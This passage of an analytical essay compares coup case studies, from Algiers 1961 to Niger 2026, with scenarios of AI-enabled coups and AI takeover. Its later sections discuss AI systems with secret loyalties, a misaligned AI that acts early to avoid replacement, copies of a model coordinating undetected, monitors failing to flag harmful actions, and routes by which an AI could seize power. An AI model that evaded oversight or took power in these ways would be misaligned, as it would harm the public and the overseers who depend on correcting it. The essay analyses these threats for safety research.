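On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle spoke on radio and television in his general's uniform. He dismissed the plotters as a handful of retired generals and forbade every soldier to carry out their orders. Most of the soldiers in Algeria were conscripts, and many had transistor radios. A conscript who heard the speech in a barracks knew that the others had heard it too, and that any of them could legally disobey a rebellious officer. Many conscripts refused orders, and officers who had been thinking of joining the generals had to wonder whether their own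 men would follow them. The putsch collapsed within three days, and Challe gave himself up.

Retired generals have no troops under their command, so their coups can help separate the effect of credibility from that of obedience. Challe and Salan, who helped lead the 1961 Algiers putsch, should have been highly credible to officers who had served under them. This probably helps explain why some regiments joined, but the rest of the army did not. The case therefore suggests that current office matters more than reputation, though the evidence is limited because reputation also favored de Gaulle. He was more famous than any of the plotters, and about three-quarters of French voters had backed his Algerian policy in a referendum that January.

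Martin considers Algiers one of the best examples of a coup that nonviolent resistance defeated. Another is the Kapp Putsch of 1920, in which right-wing plotters took over the German capital. Holding it gained them little, because civil servants refused to cooperate and bank officials would not honour the plotters' cheques without signatures they could not get.

### Ghana in 1967 and 1981

Ghana had two coup attempts led by similarly junior officers, with opposite results. On 17 April 1967, Lieutenant Samuel Arthur and two other young officers drove into the capital, Accra, with about 120 soldiers from a reconnaissance squadron. They killed General Emmanuel Kotoka, a leader of the ruling junta, and announced on the radio that they had taken power. Singh calls the confusion that followed a "fog of coup".

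The confusion ended once loyal middle-ranking officers met the plotters face to face and arrested them. Radio listeners had no way to tell whether Arthur spoke for half the army, but anyone who met him would have seen that he was a lieutenant with one squadron. So his message may have worked only until someone senior enough came to check it.

Jerry Rawlings also had a small force when he overthrew Ghana's elected president, Hilla Limann, on 31 December 1981. He was a flight lieutenant, equal in rank to an army captain, and the government had retired him from the military two years earlier. He stayed in power until 2001.

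Rawlings had already led one successful coup, in June 1979, when he and other young officers overthrew General Fred Akuffo's military government. He governed for a few months before handing over to Limann. Soldiers who heard him on the radio in 1981 knew who he was, and they knew that the lower ranks had risen for him before and that everyone else in the barracks remembered it. Singh's two statistical predictors, rank and the outcome of earlier coups, give opposite predictions for the 1981 coup.

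Like Challe, Rawlings had a reputation but no office. Challe's reputation was strongest among officers, who needed conscripts to obey them, while Rawlings was popular with the enlisted men, who held the weapons and could act without their officers. His success is an exception to the rule about rank, but perhaps not to the importance of position, which includes a plotter's standing. However, if researchers notice a plotter's standing only after the plotter wins, position will seem to explain every success. To test this explanation, they would need evidence from before the coup, such as intelligence reports on whom soldiers admired.

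Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed Singh's book for The Strategy Bridge, suspects that plotters can send a convincing message, or even reach a microphone, only because soldiers already think the government has no right to rule. She points out that several coup attempts against Rawlings failed in his early years in power, arguably because he was popular, and that Singh does not examine them.

Singh rejects the idea that popular opinion matters. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he cites 300 hours of conversations with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, along with worldwide statistics, and sees no reason to believe that soldiers hesitate to attempt a coup when the public opposes them. This doesn't fully answer Rabinowitz, who also asks what the soldiers themselves thought of the government. An officer may truthfully remember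 joining the side he expected to win, but he may have expected it to win because nobody in the barracks respected the president.

Like Orbach, Rabinowitz criticizes Singh's choice of cases, particularly one from Ghana. In 1975 the country's military ruler, Acheampong, purged middle-ranking officers and concentrated power in his own hands. Most researchers would call this a self-coup or an ordinary purge, and Rabinowitz thinks it offers little support for Singh's theory because nearly all autocrats do something similar. Orbach complains that Singh took most of the cases from one army. This does remove some of the differences that spoil comparisons between countries, since Arthur and Rawlings dealt with the same institution, but Ghana alone can't show whether the theory holds in armies with other traditions.

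### Japan, February 1936

Orbach looks for such armies before 1950. The junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936 had a real chance of success on the first day, because the army's leaders were divided and the generals who favoured the revolt were at first better placed than those who opposed it. If those generals had prevailed, the revolt might have become a coup from the top.

Emperor Hirohito prevented this by telling the generals that he would lead the Imperial Guard against the revolt himself if they did not put it down. The plotters' senior allies, who had always been ambivalent, deserted them, as did many of the plotters' own soldiers. The plotters did not fight to the end, although they could expect a firing squad. The army took three more days to end the revolt only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the middle of the capital.

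Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's claims that ideology does not matter in coups and that civilians have little influence on them. The emperor's word was final because of what Japanese soldiers believed about him, and the courtiers around him were civilians. Orbach's point about ideology is good, but his point about civilians is weaker because the emperor was also the constitutional supreme commander of the armed forces. He held the highest position in Japan, and once he had spoken, each officer could be sure that the others would obey. Singh's theory can explain why a single order changed so many minds, but not why the emperor's order had that effect.

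A few years earlier, a group of middle-ranking officers called the Cherry Blossom Society had planned to massacre Japan's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. They gave up more easily, backing down twice when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Since they never made an open move, a dataset of coup attempts would leave them out and so overstate how often middle-ranking officers succeed.

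### Turkey, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers occupied the state broadcaster, TRT, and announced that they had taken power. They also entered the offices of the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. By the next day the coup had failed. A CNN Türk journalist, quoted by Informed Comment (2017), thinks the plotters wrongly assumed that the announcement on TRT would discourage opposition. Other channels defied the plotters. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to seize, addressed the country by mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup.

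Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on broadcasting is somewhat dated, because plotters in a modern country can't silence every channel. Rabinowitz also treats Turkey as a problem for Singh. Singh replies in the WNYC Studios interview that a coup has to look inevitable, so plotters must shut down the stations they are not using. In Turkey, everyone could hear both the plotters and the president's answer, which made it common knowledge that the fight was not over.

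Capturing one station is weaker evidence that a coup is succeeding when the country has dozens. When a country had a single radio station, the government would defend it, so plotters who were on the air had probably already defeated its defenders. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, viewers could change the channel and see that the plotters did not control the other stations. Seizing a single broadcaster probably no longer convinces people that the plotters have won, and may even draw attention to what they have failed to seize.

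Plotters can still sometimes control the news. When the head of Thailand's army took power in 2014, television and radio stations carried only military announcements. Unlike the Turkish plotters, he was in a position to shut down the other channels.

The plotters' main weakness was that they did not have the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar. They tried to persuade him and then to force him, but he refused, and they held him hostage at his headquarters, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*. *Turkey's Failed Coup*, an analysis of the plotters' motives, judges that with backing from the top, all the army units would probably have followed. Without it, the plotters sent orders to every unit through the general staff's own communications, to make it look as if all the senior officers supported the coup. But commanders who opposed the coup could still contradict them. General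 Ümit Dündar, who led the First Army, told Erdoğan about the plot and said publicly that only a small group was involved.

Sources disagree about how senior the plotters were and how well they planned. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) says that they acted outside the chain of command and therefore failed to gather enough forces. DW's *Coup failure* says that three of the country's most senior generals led the coup, and calls its strategy "solid and comprehensive". WNYC Studios introduced the coup as a textbook failure. A researcher could therefore record it as a well-planned coup from the top or as one by officers who bypassed the hierarchy and lacked troops, depending on the source. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a general who takes part without the support of the general staff has high rank but can't use most of the army.

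*Turkey*, by the political scientists Esen and Gumuscu, also considers legitimacy. They argue that the ruling party could mobilize people quickly because it controlled much of the conventional and social media, and that opposition parties preferred an elected government to an uncertain future under the army. This supports Rabinowitz. It also suggests that Singh is wrong to dismiss street protests, although nobody can know whether the crowds would have been enough to stop the coup if Akar had joined the plotters.

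Turkey's earlier coups fit the statistical pattern only loosely. In 1980 the chief of the general staff took power through the normal chain of command and met almost no resistance. Colonel Talât Aydemir's attempts in 1962 and 1963 both failed. But in 1960 a group of mostly colonels and majors succeeded, with a popular general at its head.

### The coups of 2025 and 2026

Four recent coup attempts offer a small test of the theories of Singh and of Albrecht and colleagues, because the attempts happened after the theories were formed.

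| Attempt | Leaders | Post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Colonel Michael Randrianirina | Commander of an army unit, CAPSAT | Success |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | General Horta Inta-a and Brigadier General Dinis Incanha | Inta-a was army chief of staff | Success |
| Benin, December 2025 | Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri | Outside the high command | Failure within a day |
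| Niger, August 2026 | Young soldiers and reportedly junior officers | Special forces and frontline units | Failure after nearly a day |

Rank predicts the outcome least well in Madagascar. Randrianirina was only a colonel. *Madagascar's coup leader sworn in as president* (Oelofse, 2025) calls his unit, CAPSAT, elite, but The Standard's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* reports that it mainly handles administration, personnel and logistics. In 2009, however, a mutiny at CAPSAT had tipped the balance in an earlier crisis and brought Andry Rajoelina to power. So when the unit turned against Rajoelina and joined young protesters in October 2025, other soldiers and politicians had good reason to think he would lose power. One of the colonels who had led the 2009 mutiny stood beside Randrianirina that day.

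Three days later Randrianirina declared on national radio, "We have taken the power", as JURIST's *Madagascar military unit seizes power after weeks of political turmoil* recounts. By then Rajoelina had reportedly left the country. International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) notes that the announcement immediately followed a vote in the National Assembly, so the radio message did not have to persuade many people. This was a coup during a mass uprising. Koehler and Albrecht found 22 others of this kind, all of which succeeded.

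In Guinea-Bissau, generals seized power three days after an election, before officials had announced the results. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that the junta's leader, Inta-a, was still in charge a year later and had postponed new elections until November 2028. The coup may not be evidence that high rank helps, although it looks like a typical success from the top. The Gambian newspaper The Point asserts, in *Guinea Bissau junta disarms troops loyal to former president Embalo*, that the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, masterminded the coup himself. If that is true, the generals may have had nobody to defeat. The Point also reports that the junta has since kept Embaló out of the country and disarmed soldiers loyal to him, so any arrangement between them did not last.

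Benin fits the pattern well. Soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon and put Tigri in charge, but loyal troops regained control the same day with help from Nigeria. As in Turkey, the plotters went on air while most of the army was still against them or undecided.

The soldiers who rebelled in Niger in August 2026 captured an important air base in the capital and attacked the presidential palace but never made a public statement, according to New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026). Commanders elsewhere therefore had no official way of learning who the rebels were or what they wanted. The rebels seem to have relied on private appeals instead. A captain from a parachute battalion says in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) that rebels telephoned him shortly before they moved to ask for his support, and that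 he refused. He was reading from notes on state television and also accused several foreign governments without evidence, so his story may be propaganda. If the call happened, it was the sort of private request that Singh would expect to fail.

Force mattered a great deal to the outcome. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the rebels outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake the base, and held out until Russia's Africa Corps attacked them from the ground and the air. The Africa Corps probably has only 200 to 300 people in the country, but it is an unusually strong counterweight force because a foreign unit doesn't need to guess which side Niger's battalions will take, and junior officers are unlikely to win it over. General Tchiani, the junta leader, stayed silent throughout the fighting, so his survival is hard to credit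 to a speech like de Gaulle's. It fits Sutton's emphasis on firepower better than Singh's on expectations. Two weeks later, Tchiani replaced the head of the armed forces without giving a reason, according to ABC News' *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026).

Ben Hammou's analysis for allAfrica helps explain why soldiers in such a weak position would attempt a coup. Junior officers and frontline soldiers bear the hardships of the war against jihadists but have little say in how the junta fights it. Like the army chief who feared a purge, they may have thought waiting was more dangerous than acting.

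No event since August 2026 appears to meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. Some people used the word "coup" for the Polish prime minister's order in October to remove judges from the constitutional court, but nobody was trying to unseat the chief executive. Earlier in the year, American forces captured Venezuela's president and jihadists launched a major offensive in Mali, but those attacks came from outside the state.

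Only Inta-a counts as an elite officer in Albrecht and colleagues' sense, and he won. The other three attempts were combat officer coups, of which one succeeded. If elite officers really do succeed 76.4 percent of the time and combat officers 29 percent, the probability of these four results is

0.764 × 0.29 × 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.112

If every coup had an even chance regardless of its leader, the probability would be

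0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.063

The results are therefore about 1.8 times as likely if the historical pattern still holds as if it does not. Without Guinea-Bissau, where Embaló's role is in doubt, the ratio falls to about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. With the usual mix of leaders, it would take roughly 26 coup attempts to produce odds of twenty to one.

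## An AI that works inside institutions

An AI system has no rank, but institutions already delegate to AI some of the command, access and standing that make up a coup plotter's position. An AI working inside an institution may be able to give instructions, run important systems, work close to decision-makers, and tell them what everyone else is doing. Each of these helps an officer who leads a coup, but an AI would have them under different conditions.

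### What an AI can hold by delegation

Soldiers obey a general's orders because they accept that the office carries a right to command. An AI that drafts and sends orders has no such office. It is like a general's aide, whose instructions people follow only while they believe the general wants them to. The Turkish plotters of 2016 briefly had this kind of authority when they sent orders through the general staff's own communications, but they lost it once senior commanders contradicted them. Most software, however, checks only whether the sender of an instruction has permission. As software does more of an institution's work, it matters less whether people would accept an AI's orders as legitimate.

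An AI comes closest to commanding troops when it controls systems. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Task Force Lexington at US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts. Such a team may have deep access to military networks, but it can't deploy a battalion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is closer to armed force. Two months after he proposed it, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command for autonomous weapons doesn't have to let an AI decide when to use them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) stated that designers built military AI only to follow instructions and left human operators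 responsible for keeping it within the law.

In the hypothetical republic, the major who commands the palace guard sees the president every day. An AI that reads a minister's messages and drafts the replies might learn of a decision even sooner. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Such a system could affect who gets to read what, though a pilot is far from running the whole process. The AI also lacks the major's freedom to sound out colleagues in private, because officials decide when to consult it and can keep a record of everything it writes.

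In Singh's theory, the most valuable of these advantages is that officers believe what they are told about what others will do. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers take control of it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If every officer knows that the others are reading the same message, its content comes close to common knowledge, even though each officer reads it privately.

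How far such a message would persuade anyone depends on how much officers trust the system. Suppose a sound system would report that the coup is winning in 90 percent of coups that succeed and 20 percent of those that fail. The report is then 4.5 times as likely in a successful coup, and the undecided officer in the earlier example needed a ratio of only 2.5. But a compromised system would make the same report either way. If the officer sees a 10 percent chance that someone has compromised it, the ratio becomes

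(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 3.25

The officer still joins. At a 30 percent chance, the ratio falls to about 2.1 and the officer stays loyal. An AI adviser could therefore be more persuasive than a chief of staff but lose that power very quickly once a rumour of tampering spread.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice already leans towards particular people. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models' investment recommendations for a fictional company in 5,757 trials. The results suggest that the models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than those of others. Neither result involves a bid for power, but an officer who asks an AI whether the army still backs the president has reason to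 care who made it and whom it works for.

### The Forethought report

In their report for Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson and colleagues worry mostly about people using AI to seize power, especially leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and more skilled than top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They identify three conditions that would make a coup easier.

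Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one person. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or leak it. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer need their consent. A president could demand this loyalty openly, since the head of state often formally heads the armed forces too. In a war or other emergency, a government could rush the systems into use before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

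An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but, like a spy, has a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or small group. Davidson and colleagues think a company's chief executive would be best placed to create such a system, especially once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to the next, until systems with that loyalty are used in the government or the military. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because so many people worked on each model. That protection has probably weakened, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

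Exclusive access means that a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading developers, and executives or officials could then keep the best systems for themselves. In 2026 Anthropic developed a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too dangerous for public release. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible because a smaller group could cause targeted disruption. But disruption alone would not give the group control, because after shutting down a ministry's computers it would still have to convince the army that it was the new government.

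The three conditions reinforce one another. For example, an official with exclusive access could ask the AI for advice on how to get obedient systems into the military. But the conditions don't all have to be present. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a president might succeed with singular loyalty alone, and is less sure that exclusive access would be enough. He also thinks a president has an easier task than a company in one respect, because the president can act openly and claim a legal right to do so, while the company has to hide a loyalty that someone might discover years later by testing an old copy of the model.

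Coup statistics are of little use for assessing the president's route, because Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies their definition to AI and concludes that AI systems can contribute to a coup, but that coordination among them isn't enough to make an event a coup. The paper considers a ruler's gradual consolidation of power separately and judges it probably the more plausible danger, because it doesn't require a coalition of AI systems acting on their own.

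### From human plotters to a misaligned AI

*AI-enabled coups*, the Alignment Forum post announcing the report, says that the report's scenarios largely carry over to takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In both cases, people build AI with superhuman abilities and give it a role in important institutions, and it then takes power, either for a small group or for itself. That difference changes how each of the three conditions would arise.

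| Condition | With a human leader | With an AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | The leader can claim a right to obedience | The AI has no such right to claim |
| Secret loyalty | The leader has someone build it in | Hidden goals could arise in training by accident |
| Exclusive access | The leader keeps the best systems from others | The AI has its own abilities, though rival systems may match them |

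An AI has no right to be obeyed, which matters most in institutions where people still do the work. Officers might accept a general or a vice president as head of state, but it is hard to imagine them accepting an AI that handles procurement. An AI acting on its own behalf would therefore need a human figurehead, institutions with few people left in them, or enough force to rule without being accepted.

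Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, suggested that any company able to give an AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI also had one of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have good evidence that the AI was loyal, and could have trained it to pass outsiders' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own. He expects secret loyalties to become feasible before an AI can hide its own goals from its developers, because people planting a loyalty would have a large research effort behind them, while an AI with accidental goals would have to work out by itself how to pass every test.

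Filan's worry still applies to what happens after a coup. A leader who trusts an AI to seize power can't easily have people supervise it, since most people would oppose the plan. If the leader has misjudged the AI, the coup might succeed but leave the AI in control of the country.

The *AI-enabled coups* post says that work on human coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Some readers challenged its priorities, and one replied that on those numbers a human takeover might be good news, because it could end the competition that makes AI takeover likely. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20 percent chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of it. A human takeover that ruled out an AI takeover would then cut the expected loss from 20 percent to 10 percent.

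The calculation assumes that human takeovers replace good and bad futures in equal proportion. A reply in the same discussion argues that they would mostly replace futures that would have been good, because an AI that seizes a country and then gives it to the coup leader is probably following its instructions, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The reply concedes that some measures against human coups could increase the risk from AI. Another commenter suggested that leaders who fear such coups might put their own allies in charge of AI companies, as rulers have long done with their armies.

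### Would 10 percent be enough?

Davidson uses Singh's theory, which he finds "fairly compelling", to explain how a minority could win. In the AXRP interview, he describes a tenth of an army storming key buildings, intimidating the main commanders and announcing that the military supports a new leader. Filan thought AI systems with varied loyalties would be harder to use this way. Davidson answered that having 10 percent of them secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90 percent "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

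Very small forces have carried out successful coups. Davidson and colleagues cite De Bruin's book for a 1967 coup in Dahomey by 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that they say only ten soldiers carried out. Their example of 150 soldiers overthrowing Gabon's president, Léon M'ba, is a poor one because French troops restored him within days, which makes the coup a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

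In the coordination model, 10 percent is too few if everyone else is free to choose. The coup in the earlier example needed half the commanders, and a leader who already controlled a fifth barely succeeded. A leader with a tenth would need another 40 percent of the total, or 44 percent of the uncommitted commanders, which is above the 37.5 percent limit. Davidson's version avoids this limit because the other systems never choose a side, so the plotters don't have to persuade them and only need more force than whoever still resists.

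A coup that relies on a few secretly loyal units works only if almost all the others stay passive. Suppose 10 of 100 equally strong units are secretly loyal, and the coup succeeds if at least 81 of the other 90 do nothing. If each of the 90 has a 90 percent chance of doing nothing, independently, the coup succeeds about 59 percent of the time. If the chance is 80 percent, it succeeds only about 1 percent of the time.

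The result changes if the 90 units run copies of one model and all respond in the same way. The coup then succeeds 90 percent of the time if they all stay passive and 80 percent of the time if they all resist. An army of identical systems might not contain even one loyal formation of the kind Luttwak warned about.

If AI weapons stop during a constitutional dispute, the advantage goes to whoever has weapons that still work. Designers could easily choose this default, since stopping seems safer than picking a side. The obvious alternative is to have AI systems defend the lawful government, but they would then have to decide which government is lawful, as officers in Moscow did in 1991.

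### Where the comparison with officers breaks down

Human plotters have to recruit one another, and any recruit may inform the authorities. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a plot with 100 members has a 63 percent chance of betrayal. A thousand copies of one AI model might carry little more risk of betrayal than a single member, because they probably share the same goals. They may also be able to coordinate without a broadcast or meeting. Each copy can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place, so the common knowledge that human plotters struggle to create could exist from the start.

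The same similarity helps investigators, because if one copy reveals a plan during testing, they learn something about all the others. Copies can also behave differently when they have different tasks and information, so they may not coordinate perfectly.

AI systems from different companies would have to negotiate, but a few parties can often reach a deal. Rivalry between them wouldn't necessarily protect people either. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire despite fighting other Spaniards during the campaign. One system might warn people about the others, but if they all accused one another, people might not know which to believe.

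Automation also removes the people whose hesitation stops coups, such as the conscripts in Algiers and the bank officials in the Kapp Putsch. Davidson and colleagues consider this reluctance a crucial check on power, and they want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. An AI trained this way might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But a flaw in the training could affect every copy of the AI, whereas conscripts each decide for themselves.

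Unlike an officer's authority, an AI's access usually depends on a contract or a setting that someone else controls. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Defense Department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October. Dismissing every officer who had trained at the same academy would be much harder. But even this fast-tracked migration was unfinished on 11 September, and a coup can be over in a day. To stop one this way, officials would need to be able to cut off the AI's access at once and do without the system afterwards.

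Like an officer who fears a purge, a misaligned AI that expected its operators to replace it might have reason to act early, even if it would probably fail. Withdrawing its access slowly, with plenty of notice, could therefore be riskier than either leaving it in place or cutting it off immediately.

Officials also have to know when to withdraw access. Developers often use one AI to monitor another, and train the monitor on human judgements of what looks dangerous. If people can't recognise a harmful action even after careful inspection, this training won't reward the monitor for flagging it. A ruler who suspects a general can question other officers, but someone who supervises very capable AI systems might get polished answers from all of them and be unable to tell which are true. This can happen without the systems conspiring, as long as they are good at producing work that reviewers approve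 of.

### Losing control without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI tries to seize power. States and economies serve people partly because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and competition discourages any one institution from limiting its use of AI. Davidson and colleagues draw a related comparison to resource-rich countries, whose governments often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable too.

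Unlike a coup, this process has no uncommitted commanders and no first hours in which people could resist. Officials might keep the legal right to switch off the AI systems but find that hospitals, payments and the army no longer work without them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes an early form of this dependence. Rulers have long needed armies and feared them. AI similarly makes the state more capable while making its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them.

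*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. It is fair to ask this of Kulveit and colleagues, who give good reasons to expect weaker pressure on institutions to serve people. Voters and courts can still act while they have some power left. In 2026, governments could still replace an AI supplier, and gradual disempowerment would be much further along if they no longer could.

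### Several suppliers as a counterweight

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments use AI from several independent developers to build military systems, and that no single person control enough of those systems to stage a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson notes that arms manufacturers don't seem to have launched coups, partly because several companies would have to collude. Dividing control in this way resembles a ruler's use of counterweight forces, which De Bruin found make coups less likely to succeed.

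The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers for everyday use. On 31 August 2026, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on its generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This should make a false report from any one AI adviser less dangerous, because officers can ask another. We can infer little from this about weapons, and the suppliers may be less independent than they seem. Davidson and colleagues point out that separate contractors could all depend on the same developer's AI to design their systems, so a flaw in that AI might reach all of them.

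Counterweight forces have a reason to resist a coup, since a new regime might disband them. An AI system from a second supplier has no such reason unless its developers give it one. It adds nothing to the defence if it defaults to inaction.

Extra suppliers could then make matters worse. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of carrying a secret loyalty, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is only 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one does is

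1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

If each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, relying on a single supplier carries a 10 percent risk. If one compromised supplier could win while the others stood by, as in Davidson's 10 percent suggestion, buying from three would nearly triple the risk. If the other two would resist, the plotters would probably need to compromise at least two, and the chance of that is about 3 percent. A military that relies on several suppliers therefore needs to find out, before a crisis, what each system would do if another turned against the government.

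## An AI that acts from outside

Elite officers succeed in about three-quarters of their coup attempts, while most combat officers and civilian plotters fail. An outside AI has no delegated role in the institutions it would have to overcome, so it starts further from power than any of these groups. A simple extrapolation suggests that it would almost certainly fail, however well it planned.

The data can't support that inference, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts by state insiders. Even the captain at the supply depot, the weakest plotter in the hypothetical republic, has a uniform and can walk into a barracks. An outside AI would have a worse position than any plotter in the data and might plan far better, so applying the trend to it would mean extrapolating on both position and planning. Past plotters probably varied too little in skill to show what exceptional planning can do.

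Also, when outsiders succeed with help, the datasets mostly record the people they recruited, not the outsiders themselves. The CIA-backed coup in Iran in 1953, for example, is in the data only because Iranians carried it out.

### Three routes to power

An outside AI could try to recruit insiders to act for it. Coup evidence bears most directly on this route, because people would carry out the coup. Like other plotters, they would have to convince uncommitted commanders, any of whom might inform the authorities. The AI would do better to recruit one chief of staff than many captains, but senior officers are harder to recruit. The army chief in the earlier example would want a 75 percent chance of success before agreeing.

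An outside AI could instead become an embedded AI by acquiring a position before it made any open move. The coup evidence then applies to what happens after that. It is little help in judging how hard the position is to get, because researchers record the office a plotter held when the attempt began but not how the plotter got it.

Coup evidence is least relevant to the third route, in which an AI overpowers institutions without their cooperation. Coup plotters use the state's own soldiers and offices, whereas an invader brings a separate force and doesn't need the defenders to obey. In 1979 the Tanzanian army, which had no position inside the Ugandan state, overthrew Idi Amin by defeating his troops. Revolution may be a closer comparison if the AI built up a large following outside the government, since revolutionaries also start without office. The outcome of an invasion or a revolution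 depends heavily on numbers, supplies, weapons and allies.

Expectations still matter in a war or a revolution, because soldiers desert a side that seems to be losing. Conquerors can also combine the two. Cortés brought a few hundred Spaniards to Mexico, and thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule did much of the fighting.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) was an early attempt to find such classes for AI more capable than humans. It used six: the arrival of a much more intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products. It did not include coups, conquests or revolutions.

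Estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and the method. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of roughly 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff calls this second measure takeover, but it isn't the probability that an AI overthrows anyone, and it could include outcomes that are good for people.

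Small choices change such estimates a great deal. For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption and updates it on the record. If n threatening inventions have appeared and none has wiped out humanity, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

With seven such inventions the risk is about 6 percent, and with eighty it is about 0.6 percent. The two estimates draw on the same history and differ only in which inventions the forecaster counted as threatening. For takeover attempts by an outside AI, n is zero, so the formula just returns its starting value of one-half.

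Adding coups to the list wouldn't settle much, because one forecaster could cite the 50 percent success rate of all attempts, another the 29 percent rate for combat officers, and a third the much lower rate among all plots, including those that nobody carried out. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. For example, the more weight a forecaster gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worrying AI looks. That comparison belongs with the third route, because other animals had no institutions for humans to infiltrate.

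In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk lack a foundation because there is no useful reference class for it. They still draw on history when they expect AI to spread through society about as slowly as electricity and computers did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to this use of history, arguing that AI's effects might arrive gradually even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

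### Can intelligence obtain power?

The comparison between an AI and a badly placed officer holds only if a bad position is hard to escape. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, dispute this in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. They say such an AI would begin as software without a body but would still win a conflict with humanity as easily as a modern chess program beats the best players. A spectator can be sure that the program will win without knowing any of its moves in advance. By the same logic, people's inability to say how an AI would get money, machines or soldiers is weak evidence that it couldn't.

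Chess players start with equal forces, though, and an outside AI would not. A strong player can give up a knight, or even the queen, and still beat a weak one, but nobody can checkmate with a lone king. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI, unlike a chess player, could add to its forces during the conflict. The argument then depends on how quickly it could do so and whether anyone would notice.

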